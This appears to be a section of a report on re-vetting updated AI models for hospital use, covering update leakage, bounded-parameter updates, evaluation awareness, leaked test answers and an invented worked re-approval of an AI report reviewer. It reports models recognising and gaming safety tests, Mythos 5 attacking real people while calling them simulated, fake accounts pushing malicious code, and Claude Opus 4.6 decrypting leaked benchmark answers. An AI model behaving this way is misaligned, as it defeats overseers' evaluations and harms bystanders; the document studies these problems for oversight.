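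PCCPs, the advance plans for changing medical devices, only make sense if changes stay where the maker said they would. In the experiments, they mostly didn't. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on 2,000 medical exam questions changed 22.1% of its decisions on medical questions, as intended, but also 9.9% of its decisions on everything else. Average accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, which didn't show that 7.7% of the non-medical decisions had switched between right and wrong. Another update was meant to teach the model to file science news under business. In the training questions, science was always answer D and business was always answer C, so the model partly learned to prefer C. Its accuracy outside news classification fell by 10.5 points.

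The developer can reduce leakage by giving the model a sample of ordinary questions without answers during training and penalising it for departing from its predecessor's decisions on them. This cut leakage from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news update. Six updates trained this way, three on each of two models, earned certificates for leakage below 5% after 200 to 1,750 cases, while none of the versions trained without the penalty did. On Qwen, the method reduced an already small improvement in medicine.

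A limit of 5% is loose for clinical work, since it lets one decision in 20 change where nothing was supposed to. It is also an average, so some groups of cases can change far more than others. One update changed 5.3% of the decisions outside its envelope, but about 90% of those on a closely related type of question. The hospital would therefore need a separate certificate for every group of cases it particularly cares about.

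Again, no update could earn a certificate for free text, because the substance of 11% to 21% of the answers changed when Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models on open-ended chat. They suggest reducing long answers to decisions that a tester can compare. A hospital could do this for discharge summaries by checking whether both versions of the model list the same allergies and doses, but this would not test the rest of the summary.

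### Keeping the parameters within safe limits

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent regressions instead of detecting them. Before an update, an algorithm gives each parameter a range of permitted values. It calculates the lowest accuracy on the model's existing task that any combination of values within those ranges could produce, and makes the ranges as wide as it can while keeping that accuracy above a chosen minimum. If later training pushes a parameter outside its range, the software moves it back. The guarantee therefore holds whatever data the update uses, even if someone chose it maliciously.

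The algorithm measures accuracy on a sample, so it needs a safety margin:

margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With N = 1,000 test cases and an accepted chance of error of β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the model must score at least 93.9% everywhere within the ranges to guarantee 90% accuracy. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

The worst-case calculation becomes more pessimistic in larger networks, so the permitted ranges for the early layers can shrink to almost nothing, leaving the model little room to learn. In their tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only one simple layer on top of a fixed model, to recognise hate speech or classify the sentiment of a text. This is a much easier task than guaranteeing the behaviour of a fine-tuned chatbot. The guarantee also covers only the property the developer specified, so a model guaranteed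 to keep its accuracy could still stop refusing harmful requests.

For most hospitals, the most practical of these ideas is to run both versions on real work and have experts review the cases where they disagree. This needs no special training method, and it still helps as an informal check when the output is free text.

### When a model recognises the test

Physicians know when they are being tested. This hardly matters for a test of knowledge, because nobody can decide to know an answer, but it matters much more for a test of conduct, since a surgeon may scrub more carefully in front of an inspector.

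The same problem affects tests of how AI models behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Changing supplier may not help for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones.

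A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit, awareness of being tested shaped a significant choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how far to discount the results.

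The main danger in re-vetting is that the two versions respond differently to being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Took the shortcut, no line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
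| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The successor looks 23 points better without the line and 46 points better with it. The work covers a single task, and peralice, who did it in a couple of days, calls it very tentative. Still, it shows how a paired comparison could exaggerate an improvement even when both versions face the same test.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but giving it an objective for the evaluation did, moving performance one way when the stated objective was correct and the opposite way when it was wrong. The work comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing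 that its models behave better in use than in tests, but the effect of the stated objectives is harder to attribute to that interest than the overall gap is.

An incident in July 2026 gave AISI reason to count bad behaviour against a model even if the model thought nothing was real. During a security test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

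Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test. If two organisations with this much access can't settle the question, a hospital can't either. It should count a bad result in full, treat a good one as provisional, and get as much evidence as possible from the model's real work.

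### Leaked questions and related examiners

A successor may also have seen the questions before. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. The test's answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and other public pages, where a model could find them while taking the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

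Leaks are a particular problem when a hospital compares versions, because the successor usually has newer training data. In the 1,000-case example, the successor got only ten more cases right than the predecessor, so ten leaked questions could account for the whole difference if the predecessor had got them wrong. The hospital should therefore include cases that arose after the successor's training data ended, keep them off the internet, and make the supplier agree not to train on them.

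Examiners can be unreliable too. Usama and Qadir used one Qwen model to judge whether another Qwen model's chat answers had changed in substance, and they didn't measure its errors against human judgments. Models from the same family may have the same gaps in knowledge. If neither the successor nor the judge has learned that a drug was withdrawn, the judge will pass a summary that recommends it. Pu and colleagues warn that if a self-improving system's update can also revise the evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the test has changed.

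DISCERN uses an AI judge more safely. The judge can help choose which disagreements an expert should mark, but never gives the verdict. Balachandran proves that even a hostile judge can only waste experts' time, provided every disagreement has some minimum chance of reaching an expert.

### A worked re-vetting

The following case is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

A company sells a program that drafts discharge summaries. Whenever the company edits a template or a drug list, it runs automatic safety tests, such as checking that summaries still include every allergy. The tests produce 500 reports a day, of which about ten show a real fault. An AI reviewer signs off the routine reports, which nobody else checks, and sends the rest to an engineer. The reviewer's supplier now offers a fine-tuned successor that can also handle reports from a new testing tool.

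A needless referral by the reviewer wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a wrong sign-off lets a fault through. The company decides that the successor must sign off fewer than 1 in 100 faulty reports. At that limit, one fault would get through about every ten days, which is acceptable only because a later check should catch the faults in these routine tests.

#### The record and the scope

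The supplier provides a record of everything that changed. It fine-tuned the same foundation model on 4,000 old reports and the engineers' decisions about them. It also changed the serving software but kept the same instructions. The record lists every training run, including two that the supplier discarded. Before training, the supplier declared that the changed model should handle only reports from the new tool differently.

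The company then compares the successor's proposed work with what the predecessor was permitted to do. The supplier says the successor can also rerun failed tests and close fault reports, but the predecessor had no authority to do either, so the company leaves both out. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about robots, that any claim of trustworthiness holds only for a particular configuration, set of tasks and structure of authority. The successor also inherits the predecessor's restrictions, including the ban on editing reports.

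#### Old tests and fresh ones

The test runs both versions on the 1,000 reports originally used to approve the predecessor. The table at the start shows the results, with 40 fixes and 30 regressions. Engineers read all 70 cases.

| | Needless referrals | Wrong sign-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the successor fixed | 38 | 2 |
| New errors it made | 24 | 6 |

The successor is more accurate overall because it refers fewer reports needlessly, but it makes six wrong sign-offs, compared with its predecessor's two. That difference could easily be chance. However, all six reports contained tests that the software had skipped, and the successor treated "skipped" as "passed", so the company rejects it.

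The supplier trains a second candidate with examples of skipped tests, and penalises it for departing from the predecessor's decisions on other reports. This candidate is a new successor, so its vetting starts from the beginning. It passes the old test with no new wrong sign-offs, but the supplier has now seen what went wrong on that test, so a pass is weaker evidence than before.

The company therefore needs faulty reports that the supplier has never seen. The rule of three gives 299 reports for a limit of 1 in 100. But the company had allowed for two candidates from the start, which gives a bad model two chances to pass by luck, so it halves the accepted chance of error for each from 5% to 2.5%. This raises the number to 368, or about 37 days' worth at ten faulty reports a day. The company could reduce that number by using the power prior to count part of the predecessor's record, but after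 the first candidate's failure it gives that record no weight.

Two engineers mark the decisions without knowing which version made them. The company also runs the reports a second time with an added line saying that this is a test. The candidate wrongly signs off none of the 368 in either run. If the line had changed the candidate's decisions, the company would have relied less on these results and extended the next stage.

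#### From shadowing to sign-off

The successor then spends 30 days in shadow deployment, receiving every real report while only the predecessor's decisions take effect. Because the reports are real, the successor has fewer cues to distinguish them from its eventual work. The versions disagree on 150 of 15,000 reports, and 75 of those come from the new tool, where the supplier had declared a change. The other 75 are about 0.5% of the 14,000 reports from the older tools, below the company's preset limit of 1%.

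Engineers check all 150 disagreements and find no wrong sign-offs by the successor. They also check 300 reports on which the versions agreed, because the successor can repeat its predecessor's mistakes, and comparing the two would not reveal them. Three hundred clean reports rule out only shared errors that occur at a rate above about 1%.

The successor then starts work on one product, with 50 reports a day, and an engineer countersigns every sign-off before it takes effect. This continues until the successor has handled 1,000 reports and the engineer is satisfied that it no longer needs such close checking. The 1,000 reports take four working weeks and, at two minutes each, about 33 hours of the engineer's time.

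The changed model regains permission to sign off alone for one kind of test at a time, and permission for reports with skipped tests is restored last. Permission applies only to this exact version and expires after a year or at the next change, whichever comes first.

The company had planned to have engineers review ten random reports a day from then on. But if the successor were at its limit, only 1 report in 5,000 would be a wrong sign-off, and the engineers would find fewer than one a year. Instead, the company keeps the predecessor running in the background for three months so that engineers can review new disagreements between the two models. It also slips a few reports with known faults into the queue every week.

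Throughout, the company can restore the predecessor because it has kept the parameters, instructions and serving software together. It decides in advance to roll back after one wrong sign-off on an allergy test, or after a day on which referrals fall by half. Any engineer can order a rollback without asking the supplier. After a rollback, engineers recheck what the successor signed off since its last clean review. They also handle the new tool's reports themselves, since the predecessor can't.

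#### When the change is minor

Two months later, the supplier wants to save money by storing the successor's parameters with less precision. Repeating the whole process would be wasteful, but the company shouldn't rely on the supplier's assurance that nothing will change. It runs both versions on 3,000 saved reports and adds the 368 faulty ones, because 3,000 ordinary reports would contain only about 60 faults.

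If the versions disagree no more often than the current version disagrees with itself on a rerun, and never on a faulty report, the change is minor. An engineer reads the few reports on which they differ, and the new version can start work within days. If they disagree more often, the company goes back to the full process. The company doesn't base this decision on the supplier's description of the change, the number of parameters altered or the computing power used.

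| Step | Medical practice that suggests it | For a minor change |
|---|---|---|
| Record of changes | The work history a licensing board examines | Still complete, but short |
| Scope check | Separate hospital privileges for each procedure; retraining for a new specialty | Confirm that tasks and authority are the same |
| Repeated and fresh tests | Board exams, and assessment of returning physicians to find gaps | Saved reports only, with an engineer reading the differences |
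| Running without authority | Returning physicians who shadow a supervisor | Skip |
| Supervised use | The direct supervision that begins a re-entry plan | Skip, but watch disagreements for a week |
| Restored permissions | A restricted licence that becomes a full one, then ongoing evaluation | Transfer the existing permission, with the same expiry date |
| Rollback | A re-entry agreement that makes the physician stop if supervision ends | Unchanged |
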